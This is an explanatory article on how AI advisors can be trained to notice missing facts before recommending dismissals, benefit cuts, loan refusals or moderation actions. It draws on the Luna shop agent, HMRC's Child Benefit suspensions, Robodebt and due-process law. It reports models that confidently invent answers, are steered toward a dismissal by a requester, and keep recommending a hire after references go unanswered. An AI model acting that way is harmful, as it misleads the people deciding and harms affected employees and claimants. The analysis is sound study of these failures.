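# Training AI advisors to ask for missing context before recommending action against a person

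## What the advisor is asked and what may be missing

An AI advisor is a language model that someone (the requester) asks what to do about another person (the affected person), such as an employee, a loan applicant, a recipient of a state benefit or the holder of an online account. The advice often concerns an adverse action, a decision that takes something from the affected person or refuses them something, such as a dismissal or an account ban. The affected person is usually not in the conversation, so they cannot correct what the requester has typed.

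A warehouse manager might tell an AI advisor that a clerk missed three shifts without notice, and ask whether to dismiss her. The manager attaches the rota, the attendance log and the company's absence policy. The leave system shows no leave for those days, but a supervisor may have approved it and never entered it. If so, she was entitled to be away, and the case for dismissal no longer holds. Whether she had leave is therefore a material fact, meaning one that could change the recommendation. A file is incomplete if it lacks any material fact.

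### What the advisor can answer

The advisor can give a verdict, put a question to the manager, recommend an inquiry (fact-finding outside the conversation) or abstain.

| Response | What the advisor might write | What the manager gets |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Three absences without notice breach the policy. Dismissal is justified." | An answer that assumes she had no leave |
| Question to the requester | "Did anyone approve leave for her on those dates that may not be in the system?" | The missing fact, if the manager knows it |
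| Recommended inquiry | "Before you decide, check with her supervisor and ask her what happened." | The missing fact from people likely to know it, after a delay |
| Abstention | "I can't recommend for or against dismissal on this file." | A warning, but no new fact |

On this file, a mild verdict is as premature as a harsh one. An advisor that recommends a written warning still assumes that the clerk had no leave, and if she did, she does not deserve the warning. Advice to drop the matter assumes that she had leave.

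Asking the manager a question, recommending an inquiry and abstaining are all deferrals, because each withholds the verdict, but they leave the manager in very different positions. A question takes a minute, but it may produce a confident "no" from a manager who has only looked at the same blank screen. An inquiry reaches the supervisor and the clerk, the people likely to know. Abstaining keeps the advisor from making a wrong recommendation but does little for the clerk, since a manager with shifts to fill tomorrow may dismiss her without advice.

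Deferral can also be a mistake. Suppose the file already held a note from the supervisor that nobody had asked for leave, and a message from the clerk admitting that she had taken the days off without telling anyone. If nothing else material is missing, asking about leave would needlessly delay the decision while her colleagues cover her shifts and she waits to learn whether she has a job. Whether to ask depends on how the answer could change the recommendation and how much harm the delay would do.

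### How a file can fall short

Unrecorded leave is the simplest kind of gap, a missing fact. Requesters often omit such facts unintentionally. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reviews evidence on people who go to court without a lawyer. In a survey by the US Federal Judicial Center, judges and court clerks described filings that omitted material information or buried it in an unreadable narrative. In a separate experiment, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same underlying facts, and the lay people were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, although there were outliers in both directions. Managers are not litigants, and many know their own absence policy well, but a manager who has never seen a leave request go unrecorded has no particular reason to mention leave.

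If a fact is buried rather than missing, the advisor should find it. When the supervisor's approval is halfway down a forwarded email thread, for example, asking for it wastes the manager's time. Models have been weak at finding such facts. Lou and Shin cite 2024 work by Liu and colleagues, who moved the relevant information around inside long prompts. Models performed best when it was at the beginning or end and substantially worse when it was in the middle.

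Another problem is that "without notice" is the manager's description, and the clerk may have texted a shift lead every morning. Someone has to hear the clerk's account, because more documents from the manager's side would help little. The rota and the log may just repeat what the manager already believes.

The accounts may then conflict. The clerk shows a message from her supervisor that she says approved the leave, and the supervisor replies that it was about a different week. The file now holds more information but supports a verdict less well. If the advisor asks the manager whom to believe, it will get an opinion, whereas the full message thread or the staffing plan as it stood on the day is more likely to settle the matter.

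Sometimes everyone agrees on what happened, but the rule is unclear. The supervisor said "fine, take the days" in a corridor, and the policy excuses "approved leave" without specifying who can approve it or in what form. More facts about the clerk's absence would not settle whether the supervisor's remark counts as approval. That question belongs with whoever wrote the policy or has the authority to interpret it.

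### A dismissal in San Francisco

Several of these gaps occurred together in a real case in August 2026. In April, Andon Labs, an AI research startup, had put an AI agent called Luna in charge of a small shop, with a $100,000 budget and the job of hiring the staff. An agent is a model that acts through software tools as well as writing text, and Luna runs on Anthropic's model Claude. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company's blog post of 14 August, which said this was the first time, to the company's knowledge, that "an AI boss has fired a human employee". The worker had been late to 17 of 23 shifts.

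Under the attendance rule Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to termination. Luna then lost the handbook from its memory. According to TechFeed, a Japanese-language site summarising a report in The Decoder, Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for the guidelines and to consider whether the worker was the right fit.

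Luna found the handbook and recommended a warning. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna agreed to dismissal only after further prompting from a human manager, who told it that the worker had already received warnings. Corbeels (2026), in *AI-Informed Dismissal*, adds that the manager described earlier offline conversations about the worker's performance. Under Luna's own rule, an earlier warning made the difference between another warning and dismissal, but Luna gave its first verdict without establishing whether there had been one. By the operator's account, that verdict was too lenient. An incomplete file can make an advisor's recommendation too lenient as well as too harsh.

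The requester supplied the new information, along with a fairly pointed suggestion. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought that the people behind the project had led Luna to its decision. The outcome may still have been right. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human manager would have acted much earlier, and a colleague told Pirate Wires (*The first human fired by AI*, 2026) that the worker had been unreliable. But the published accounts focus on the number of late arrivals and include little about the reasons for them. The manager's information supplied a missing fact but did not balance an account that came from the employer.

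Andon Labs also replayed the scenario three times with each of seven models. According to TechFeed's summary, four models recommended dismissal every time, and one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, never did. Those counts compare the models' verdicts but don't measure how readily each would have asked about earlier warnings, which matters more for the clerk.

The search for a replacement is a better example of a recommended inquiry, and it shows that an inquiry achieves little if the advisor treats the lack of an answer as a good sign. The candidate had several warning signs, including a missed interview, but the models recommended hiring in all 21 replays. After Andon Labs reminded them of the dismissed worker's conduct, they changed their advice to checking references first in 18 of the 21. In the shop itself, Luna could not reach any of the referees, but still ran a paid trial shift and recommended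 the candidate again, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. The hire fell through only because Andon Labs required one confirmed reference.

The shop is an experiment, but AI already screens job applicants in ordinary companies. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported on 3 December that employers use AI agents to score and reject résumés before a person reads them. Managers' private use of chatbots is harder to see. *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire* (Gilman, 2025) quoted a warning that companies without proper training and clear guidelines on AI "risk unfair decisions and erosion of employee trust".

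### Why advice matters when a person signs off

Luna only recommended the firing. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs all the staff, and that people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Advice differs from a decision because someone else can refuse it. In the clerk's case that person is the manager, who, unlike the model, can also call people to ask questions, may know things that aren't in the file, and is accountable for the result.

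They help only if the manager uses them. Petersson told reporters that Andon Labs would overrule Luna if it decided something unlawful or unethical, and that this dismissal was neither. That kind of review checks whether the recommendation is acceptable on the facts as presented. The clerk's dismissal could easily pass, because the policy permits dismissal for unexplained absence, the log shows three absences, and nothing in the facts presented would lead a reviewer to consider that the clerk might have been on leave.

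A recommendation can also strengthen the requester's existing suspicions. Lou and Shin argue that the perceived authority of AI may lead people without lawyers to trust wrong answers, particularly when the answer fits a theory they already held. They did not measure this effect. The same argument applies to a manager who describes the absences as "without notice" and receives a fluent paragraph that repeats the phrase and feels like a second opinion.

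In some systems, software rejects résumés before anyone reads them. The human reviewer sees only the applicants who got through, so for the rest the software's recommendation is in practice the decision. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, called a human eye in the process "crucial, especially when the decision is a firing". Human review is more useful when the advisor points out what to check. For example, if the advisor writes "This assumes she had no approved leave", a reviewer can check that in five minutes.

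### How training can teach a model to fill gaps

A model may leave that sentence out, or never ask the question behind it, partly because of how developers train it. A language model uses a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to compute how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given some text. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of writing and adjust the parameters to make the words that actually come next more probable. The model learns a great deal this way, and it also becomes good at continuing a story plausibly. If the story is about a clerk who missed three shifts, the plausible continuation may well be that the clerk had no excuse.

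Developers then fine-tune the model on examples that pair requests with the kind of reply they want. This adjusts the model in the same way as before, but uses a much smaller and more selective set of texts. If nearly all the examples pair a self-contained request with a full answer, the model learns by imitation to treat requests as complete.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes replies, a scorer grades them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model that predicts people's preferences, or an automatic check against an answer key. Suppose an automatic check awards one point for the verdict in the key and nothing for any other reply. If the model's guess about the clerk's leave has a probability *p* of leading to the right verdict, giving a verdict earns *p* points on average, while asking a question earns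 zero. Training then favors guessing whenever *p* is above zero, even if the guess leads to the wrong verdict nine times in ten. This can happen without anyone intending it. A human scorer who reads quickly and prefers replies that complete the task can push the model the same way, and may not notice the assumption.

Published results fit this account, though they do not prove it. Lou and Shin report a 2025 finding by Kirichenko and colleagues that fine-tuning models for reasoning, which makes them better at solving problems, reduced their abstention by 24% on average. Making the models larger helped little. Lou and Shin also cite a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues, which found that leading commercial models often invented an answer when they had too little information, and became more confident when given more material that was still insufficient. In the clerk's case, each document the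 manager attaches could make the model more confident in its verdict even if it doesn't address the question of leave. Both studies predate the models in use in late 2026, so the size of the effects may have changed.

Standard tests can add to the problem if developers train models to do well on them. Lou and Shin observe that legal benchmarks present facts that experts have already selected and ordered, so a high score shows that a model can reason from the facts it is given. The benchmarks give little credit for noticing that a fact is missing, which is a different skill. Rewarding the model for every question would not fix this, because it would learn to ask about leave even when the file already contains the supervisor's note and the clerk's admission. The scorer therefore has to know which files are complete.

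## What happened when agencies acted first and asked later

Auditors and courts have examined cases in which benefit agencies took money from people based on incomplete files, and have identified the missing facts. In the most recent case, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying Child Benefit to 23,794 claimants between August and October 2025 because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. It then asked them to prove that they still lived in the country. By July 2026 it had confirmed that about 14,400 of them were eligible.

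HMRC used data matching, not a language model, to compare records of the same people in two databases and flag those that did not fit together. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not software, took each decision to suspend a payment. The case still bears on AI advisors because a flag, much like a recommendation, gives an official a reason to act against somebody who has not yet said anything. The official can look for the missing facts before acting or afterwards, whether a database or a language model raised the suspicion.

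### What the travel records left out

Around 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC relies on them to report a move abroad, and it may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. It estimated that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. Unreported moves were a common cause.

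The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, compared claimants with airline passenger data and returned the names of people who appeared to have been away for at least 12 weeks. Airlines collect most of this information before departure, so the data included people who had cancelled their trips. The matching also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. So did a family that flew out of Belfast and back into Dublin, because nobody checks passports at the Irish land border. The Home Office had advised HMRC not to decide anyone's residency from these data alone.

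The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes two of the people affected. Maria, a mother in Belfast, flew to Italy for a short break and came back through Dublin. HMRC wrote that it had "no record of your return", stopped her benefit and sent a 12-page form demanding three months of bank statements, a letter from her child's school and hospital records. Simon Pilbrow, from Staines-upon-Thames, lost his benefit over a five-day holiday he had taken in Vienna two years earlier, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. He pointed out that he worked at Tesco, which would be hard to do if he lived in Austria.

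In both cases, the material fact was that the family had come home. HMRC might have had to ask Maria about this, but it probably already had good evidence about Pilbrow, since supermarkets report their employees' wages to HMRC.

### The payroll check

HMRC had checked payroll records in its pilot. In 2024 it sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. Experienced compliance staff looked up the matched claimants in Pay As You Earn, the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If someone had kept earning in the UK during or after their supposed absence from the country, HMRC dropped the case and kept paying. The payroll check removed 12% of the matches before any contact, and other checks removed a few more. HMRC then stopped payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants, asked them for evidence and judged 61% of them ineligible.

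So HMRC was already suspending payments first in the pilot. Even with the payroll check, it temporarily cut off 1,411 eligible claimants. HMRC took the 61% figure as support for stopping payments immediately.

HMRC had planned to use staff with compliance experience for the 2025 rollout, but they were not available in time, and it judged the payroll records too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, analysis and policy staff moved the payroll check to the end of the process, long after the suspension. They also lengthened the form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, which HMRC believes was the majority. The new form had 14 pages and 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. HMRC did not test the form, and had made no single senior official responsible for the exercise.

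By mid-October claimants were calling in large numbers. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of the month and ran a simplified payroll check on those already open, which led it to reinstate 5,327 payments by mid-November. That is more than a third of the 14,156 claimants it had cleared by April 2026. Running the same check at the start would have spared those people the suspension. To spare the other 8,829, some of whom may have been self-employed and so absent from payroll records, HMRC would have had to ask them before stopping their payments.

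Northern Ireland fared worst. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 2 September, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported a final count of 744 eligible claimants there out of 826, or 90%. The pilot had shown little sign of the problem. Another HMRC official told the committee in January that it had probably included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few to reveal the problem (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). The travel data were nearly worthless for this group, but a respectable average across the whole country had hidden that.

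### Why the ineligible share rose from 8% to 39%

Early results made the exercise look like an almost complete failure for months. At the January hearing, HMRC put confirmed non-compliance at just under 5% of all cases, and the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, called that a lot of pain to have gone through. Marks later supplied corrected figures as a share of closed cases: 8% were ineligible in November and December, 41% in February and 39% in July.

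The jump came mostly from the order in which HMRC closed the cases. It could clear an eligible family quickly, with a payroll record or a phone call, but had to wait before concluding that somebody had left. By December it had closed 13,800 cases, only about 1,000 of them ineligible, and 10,000 remained open. By February it had closed another 9,500, of which about 8,600 were ineligible. An estimate based on the cases closed by December would have put the ineligible share at about a fifth of its eventual level.

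HMRC also treated people who did not respond as ineligible, and the National Audit Office confirms that it ended their payments. Marks told the Treasury Committee in January that about 5,600 cases were still open because the claimants had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed these people to have left the country. HMRC later revised the interim data behind that number. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the letter announcing the correction, HMRC had mistakenly included cases that it had assessed but never opened. Neither Marks's September figures nor the auditors' breakdown of outcomes separates people who did not reply from people whose own evidence showed they were ineligible.

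A family that has emigrated will probably not answer a letter sent to its old address, but a parent who is ill, has moved across town or has given up at question 40 may not answer either. In San Francisco, Luna carried on with a hire when it could not reach the referees. HMRC instead held the lack of an answer against the person, but both filled a gap with an assumption. Some of HMRC's assumptions were wrong, and the ineligible total fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as it reconsidered cases that claimants had challenged.

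HMRC probably made errors in the claimants' favour as well. From late October it let people confirm their eligibility over the phone without documents, which the auditors thought had likely lowered the standard of proof. Some of the 14,400 may therefore have been living abroad after all.

It is hard to say how much damage the missing payroll check did, because the pilot and the rollout also differed in other ways. The pilot searched for absences in the previous 12 months and the rollout in the previous five years, a change that HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The standard of proof also differed. The pilot's 61% leaves out people whom the payroll check had already removed, while the rollout's 39% includes people whom the check would have removed. When the auditors counted every match that HMRC had investigated, the shares were 54% for the pilot and 38% for the rollout. HMRC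 attributed the remaining gap to the phone confirmations, but the totals don't show how much of it came from the longer search period instead.

### What HMRC gained by suspending first

HMRC assessed that about 9,300 people were receiving money they were not entitled to, and it estimates that stopping those payments saved around £60 million. It had hoped to save £128 million in the first year, from a larger number of cases. The auditors still called the savings significant and urged HMRC not to be put off trying new methods. If some of the claimants who did not reply were eligible, part of the £60 million is money that HMRC owed them.

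Stopping a payment also gets people's attention. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* quotes an internal HMRC report that listed "prompting customers to contact us" among the benefits of suspension. This argument has some merit. Early in the pilot, HMRC invited claimants to telephone interviews, but it abandoned the interviews because so few people attended. If nobody responds to an inquiry, the agency learns very little and keeps paying people who may have left the country.

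That prompt left eligible families without money they were due. HMRC backdated their payments, but about 1,600 of the families it eventually cleared had to wait until 2026 for confirmation. It could not tell the auditors how long, on average, families had gone without the money. Its staff handled more than 22,500 calls about the exercise. HMRC pointed out that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people, though claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive any.

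### Asking before stopping payments

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it still used suspension to prompt a reply, but later in the process. It now checks payroll records first, then writes to the claimant and keeps paying for at least a month. If the claimant doesn't reply, HMRC suspends the benefit and allows another month before deciding. If a family with one child has in fact left the country, four more weeks of payments cost about £108, which HMRC can try to recover.

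| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Restart, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before contact | After suspension | Before contact |
| Payments stop | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
| Longest first form | 14 questions | 73 questions | 15 questions |
| Ineligible share of closed cases | 61% | 39% | Almost half |

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new cases and closed about 650, of which almost half were ineligible. Marks compared that share with the 39% from the first rollout and took it as a sign that the exercise still identifies significant numbers of ineligible claims. The comparison favours the new process because the payroll check now removes many eligible people before HMRC opens a case. Excluding the 5,327 payroll clearances from the first rollout brings its ineligible share to about half as well.

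On that basis, asking first has so far made little visible difference to how well HMRC identifies ineligible claims, but it does keep eligible families who answer within the month from losing any money. The evidence is thin, because about five in six of the new cases were still open in July. If the slow ones again prove mostly ineligible, the share found ineligible will rise. HMRC has also changed which cases it selects, adding sea and rail journeys and leaving out Northern Irish claimants who travel to Ireland. Marks expects the savings to fall short of the £350 million the government originally forecast over five years, and HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference.

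### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency did worse, even though it sent people questions before finding against them. From October 2013, its software, MiDAS, compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. When the two differed, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer came within ten days, it issued a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. This account comes from a federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), which relied on the claimants' allegations because the court had to accept them at that early stage of the case.

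The file often did not show which weeks the claimant had earned the money in. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly across the quarter, which put earnings into weeks when the person had no work. The file also had no evidence that the claimant had meant to deceive, and a mismatch between two records does not show intent. The claimant had to supply the missing information on both points by replying to a message they might never have seen.

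People whom Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency accused of fraud could face a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that its software had made without human involvement, and concluded that 93% were wrong. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state, which agreed that year to pay $20 million.

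### Australia's Robodebt

The Australian government made a similar mistake with income averaging, on a far larger scale. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, it looked for people who had received too much in benefits by comparing their reported earnings with annual income from the tax office. But entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, which an annual total does not show. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, their annual income of A$26,000 looks like A$1,000 a fortnight, even while they were on benefits. If they had truthfully reported no earnings in that period, averaging would produce a debt they did not owe.

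Before Robodebt, officials had often obtained payroll details from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the payslips, which could be years old. If they did not reply or could not produce the records, the department used their average income instead. In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the government conceded that a debt calculated this way had no proper basis.

Approving the settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court said the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives while the government was pursuing them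 for debts under the scheme.

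## Which facts must be in hand before a recommendation

Before opening any files, HMRC could have worked out from its eligibility rules that it needed to know whether a family had come home. The Australian government could have worked out from its own rules that it needed to know in which fortnights a person had earned their income.

A developer can list the material facts for an advisor in the same way, by starting from the rule that would justify the adverse action and splitting it into conditions that must all hold. In the warehouse clerk's case, the rule on unexcused absence has three conditions: she was due at work, she did not come, and nobody had approved the absence. The developer then adds the excuses that the policy or the law recognises, such as sudden illness, and facts that affect how severe the response should be, such as earlier warnings. An item belongs on the list only if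 some plausible answer would change the recommendation. If the clerk's supervisor had approved the three days off, for example, where she spent them would not change the recommendation, so that question does not belong on the list.

Existing procedures for human decision-makers already list many of the facts an advisor needs. Courts and regulators have set out what an employer, lender or agency must find out before acting, and Colorado gives its unemployment adjudicators written guides. Most of these procedures bind the requester rather than the advisor, and some cover only public bodies or a single country. They are still a good starting point, because an advisor gives bad advice if it recommends dismissal before the employer has done what the procedure requires.

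### Discipline

The leading US case on dismissal without a hearing is the Supreme Court's *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). James Loudermill, a security guard for Cleveland's schools, had stated on his job application that he had no felony conviction. Eleven months after hiring him, the school board discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny and dismissed him by letter for dishonesty. Loudermill said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour, a less serious category of crime, and the Court found this plausible because he had received a fine and a suspended six-month sentence. The board needed to know whether he had lied, and it could not learn that from a criminal record.

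The Court decided a second man's case at the same time. Richard Donnelly, a bus mechanic in nearby Parma, lost his job after failing an eye examination and not accepting an offer to retake it. The examination was about driving school buses, and the file contained no reason to apply that standard to a mechanic. An appeal body reinstated him almost eleven months later, without back pay.

The Court held that when the law protects public employees from dismissal without cause, their employer must tell them the charges, explain its evidence and hear their side, in person or in writing, before dismissing them. The hearing need not be a trial, and the employer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the charges are true and that they support the dismissal. The Court pointed out that dismissal may be the wrong response even when the facts are clear. An advisor's list of required facts should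 therefore include the employee's answer to each charge and any reason to choose a milder penalty.

Private employers in the US generally have no such constitutional duty. The ruling also doesn't settle what an employee is due when the facts are disputed. Justice William Brennan noted that neither man disputed the underlying facts, and thought an employee might be due more than a chance to reply when witnesses contradict each other. If the clerk and her supervisor disagree about whether he approved her leave, the inquiry should continue after she has given her denial.

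British employers follow a more detailed sequence, set out in the *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015) from Acas, the UK's public workplace advice and conciliation service. The employer investigates first, which sometimes means meeting the employee. If there is a case to answer, it describes the allegation in writing, normally with copies of the written evidence. It decides only after a meeting where the employee can respond, present evidence and call witnesses. Where practicable, different people should conduct the investigation and the hearing. Breaking the Code does not by itself make an employer liable, but an employment tribunal can raise an award by up to 25% if the breach was unreasonable.

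The advisor therefore needs to know which stage the employer has reached. Before the investigation, "investigate" is usually the right recommendation. After a proper hearing, the same advice may delay the decision needlessly. Under the Code, both sides should avoid unreasonable delay, and if an employee keeps failing to attend the hearing without good cause, the employer should decide on the evidence available. The employer still needs evidence of the misconduct, unlike HMRC when it counted people who had not replied as ineligible.

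For the clerk, the most useful source is Acas' *Unauthorised absence and lateness*. When someone does not turn up, the employer should first check for a planned absence, then try the employee's work contact details, personal contact details and emergency contact, in that order. The manager in the example checked only the leave system. Acas lists illness, travel disruption, a bereavement and a dependant's emergency among the valid reasons for absence. It also advises employers to consider causes they could reasonably know about, even if the employee gives none. Some reasons also change the legal position. Even a mild warning could be unlawful discrimination if a pregnant employee was late because of morning sickness.

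Acas consulted on a replacement for the Code between July and September 2026. Its *draft Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* (2026) emphasises objective and proportionate fact-finding. Acas also asked in the consultation whether using AI in disciplinary processes raises issues it should address.

California has gone further and regulated discipline that software recommends. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, which Kobie (2026) calls the No Robo Bosses Act in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The law's definition of such a system includes AI whose recommendations assist a human decision, so an AI advisor that recommends dismissing the clerk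 would probably qualify.

An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The act does not define "primarily". The reviewer may use supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews, but may also use the data that produced the output. In the clerk's case, the reviewer could open the same attendance log and leave system, see that they match the recommendation and approve it. The act does not expressly require anyone to speak to her.

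California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) records that the June version was stricter and required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". The analysis also cites a software developer whose employer's system had an error in its data and, as a result, terminated him and shut him out of the building, costing him three weeks' pay. An independent investigation might matter in such a case because a reviewer who consulted only that data could have confirmed the mistake.

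The final act kept the draft's rule on failed checks. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to make the decision but can still act on other evidence. A stated assumption such as "This assumes she had no approved leave" can therefore stop the employer from using the output, because a reviewer who reads it and finds that nobody has asked the supervisor has good grounds to call the output incomplete. If the case reaches a court or the Labor Commissioner and the employee shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. A record of what the advisor flagged and what the reviewer checked would help it do so.

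### Credit

US lenders can formally request missing information instead of refusing a loan. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an application is complete once the lender has everything it "regularly obtains and considers" for that amount and type of credit. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, explains that lenders must make an effort to obtain the information, including from third parties. If the application is still incomplete, the lender has 30 days from receiving it to act on it or send a notice of incompleteness. In the notice, the lender specifies what is missing, sets a reasonable deadline and warns that it will not consider the application further if the applicant misses that deadline.

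A lender without enough data for a decision may also deny the application immediately and give incompleteness as the reason, according to *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* in the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Compliance Outlook*. If the applicant can supply the missing information, an advisor should usually recommend a notice of incompleteness instead, because it delays the decision by a few days, while a refusal makes the applicant start again.

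Not every missing item justifies a notice. Suppose a lender caps monthly debt payments at 40% of an applicant's income. An applicant earns $3,000 a month from her main job and reports another $900 from a second job without attaching a payslip for it. With the new loan, her payments would be $1,350 a month. That is 45% of her income from the main job alone but about 35% of her income from both, so the missing payslip is material. If her payments would be only $1,000, she would qualify on her main job alone, and asking for the payslip would delay the loan without changing the result.

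Regulation B largely lets the lender decide what information a complete application must contain, so a legally complete application can still lack a material fact. A lender that regularly considers only payslips may conclude that a self-employed applicant has almost no income, when a tax return would show plenty. A record can also be wrong, as when a credit report includes a debt belonging to someone with a similar name. The advisor's list of required facts should therefore include a check that each record belongs to the applicant and can establish what the lending rule depends on, such as income.

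The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, which concern discrimination claims, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes. None of these changes deals with incomplete applications.

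### Benefits

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court considered how New York City cut off welfare payments. The city already gave recipients seven days' notice and let them object in writing. One recipient, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The Court held that the city had to let recipients appear in person and question the witnesses against them before it stopped their payments, because they had little or nothing else to live on while they waited for an appeal.

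The Court was also sceptical of letters and intermediaries. Many recipients could not write well enough to make their case on paper, and written statements are a poor basis for judging who is telling the truth. The city also could not rely on the caseworker to present the recipient's side, since the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against the recipient. An AI advisor faces the same difficulty when a requester summarises what the affected person said. The summary is better than nothing, but it does not show that anyone has properly heard the person.

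In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding an in-person hearing. George Eldridge had filled in a questionnaire about his condition, and the agency had obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency told him it planned to end his benefits, explained why, and invited him to send more evidence. After he replied in writing, it stopped the payments. He could still have a full hearing later, and would receive back payments if he won.

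To decide whether that was enough, the Court weighed three factors:

- the importance of what the person stands to lose
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. On the second, it thought standard medical reports left less room for error than disputes over a witness's honesty. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called the argument about need speculative and pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped. This matters when designing an advisor around the test, because the file may not show how much the recipient depends on a payment, and a guess based on the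 type of benefit can be badly wrong.

The three factors can help a developer choose which checks to require. HMRC is not subject to the US Constitution, but the factors would support its payroll check because families stood to lose regular income, the travel data were unreliable, and HMRC already held records that could clear thousands of people. An in-person hearing for every claimant would be much harder to justify. For families that the payroll records could not clear, a short letter asking whether they had returned would address the main source of error at modest cost.

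For benefits cases, the list should separate whether a claimant earned money in a particular week, which affects what the agency should have paid, from whether they meant to deceive, which affects whether it can penalise them. Michigan's software inferred intent to deceive from a mismatch about earnings. The list should also record whether the claimant received the agency's request, because an unanswered message in an abandoned online account is not evidence of earnings or intent.

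### Moderation

In content moderation, an advisor may have the full text of a message and still not know what it means. "I know what time you finish work" is helpful from a sister offering a lift and frightening from a former partner whom the recipient has blocked. A moderator who sees only the sentence cannot tell which it is. Earlier messages might show this, and so might asking the recipient, who is often the person who reported the message.

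A post that looks like abuse can turn out to be harmless when read in full. In August 2021 a Facebook user in North America shared a picture of an Indigenous artwork whose title included the phrase "Kill the Indian". The artist had made it in response to the discovery of unmarked graves at a former residential school for Indigenous children in Canada, and the user wrote that the purpose was to raise awareness. Meta's systems flagged the post as possible hate speech, a reviewer removed it and a second reviewer upheld the removal. Meta reversed the decision after its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's moderation, took up the case. Nobody needed to ask the user for an explanation, because it was already in the post.

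Coded language can make hate speech look harmless to someone who lacks the context. Another Oversight Board case, from 2022, concerned a Croatian version of the Pied Piper story in which a piper drives rats out of the city of Knin. The video did not mention Serbs, but Knin had been the centre of a self-declared Serb state during the war of the 1990s, and most of its Serb population fled when Croatian forces retook it in 1995. Hundreds of users reported the video, and about 40 moderators found no violation before Meta reversed its decision. The Board ruled that the video was hate speech, a judgment that depended on knowing that history. An advisor in this position should recommend consulting someone who knows the region rather than relying on the account holder, who has every reason to say that the video is just about rats.

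The facts an advisor needs depend on the rule it is applying. If a platform bans a slur except when someone quotes it to condemn it, the advisor needs the rest of the thread, but not the user's age or employment history. It should be especially careful about asking for private messages, because they can expose people who have nothing to do with the complaint.

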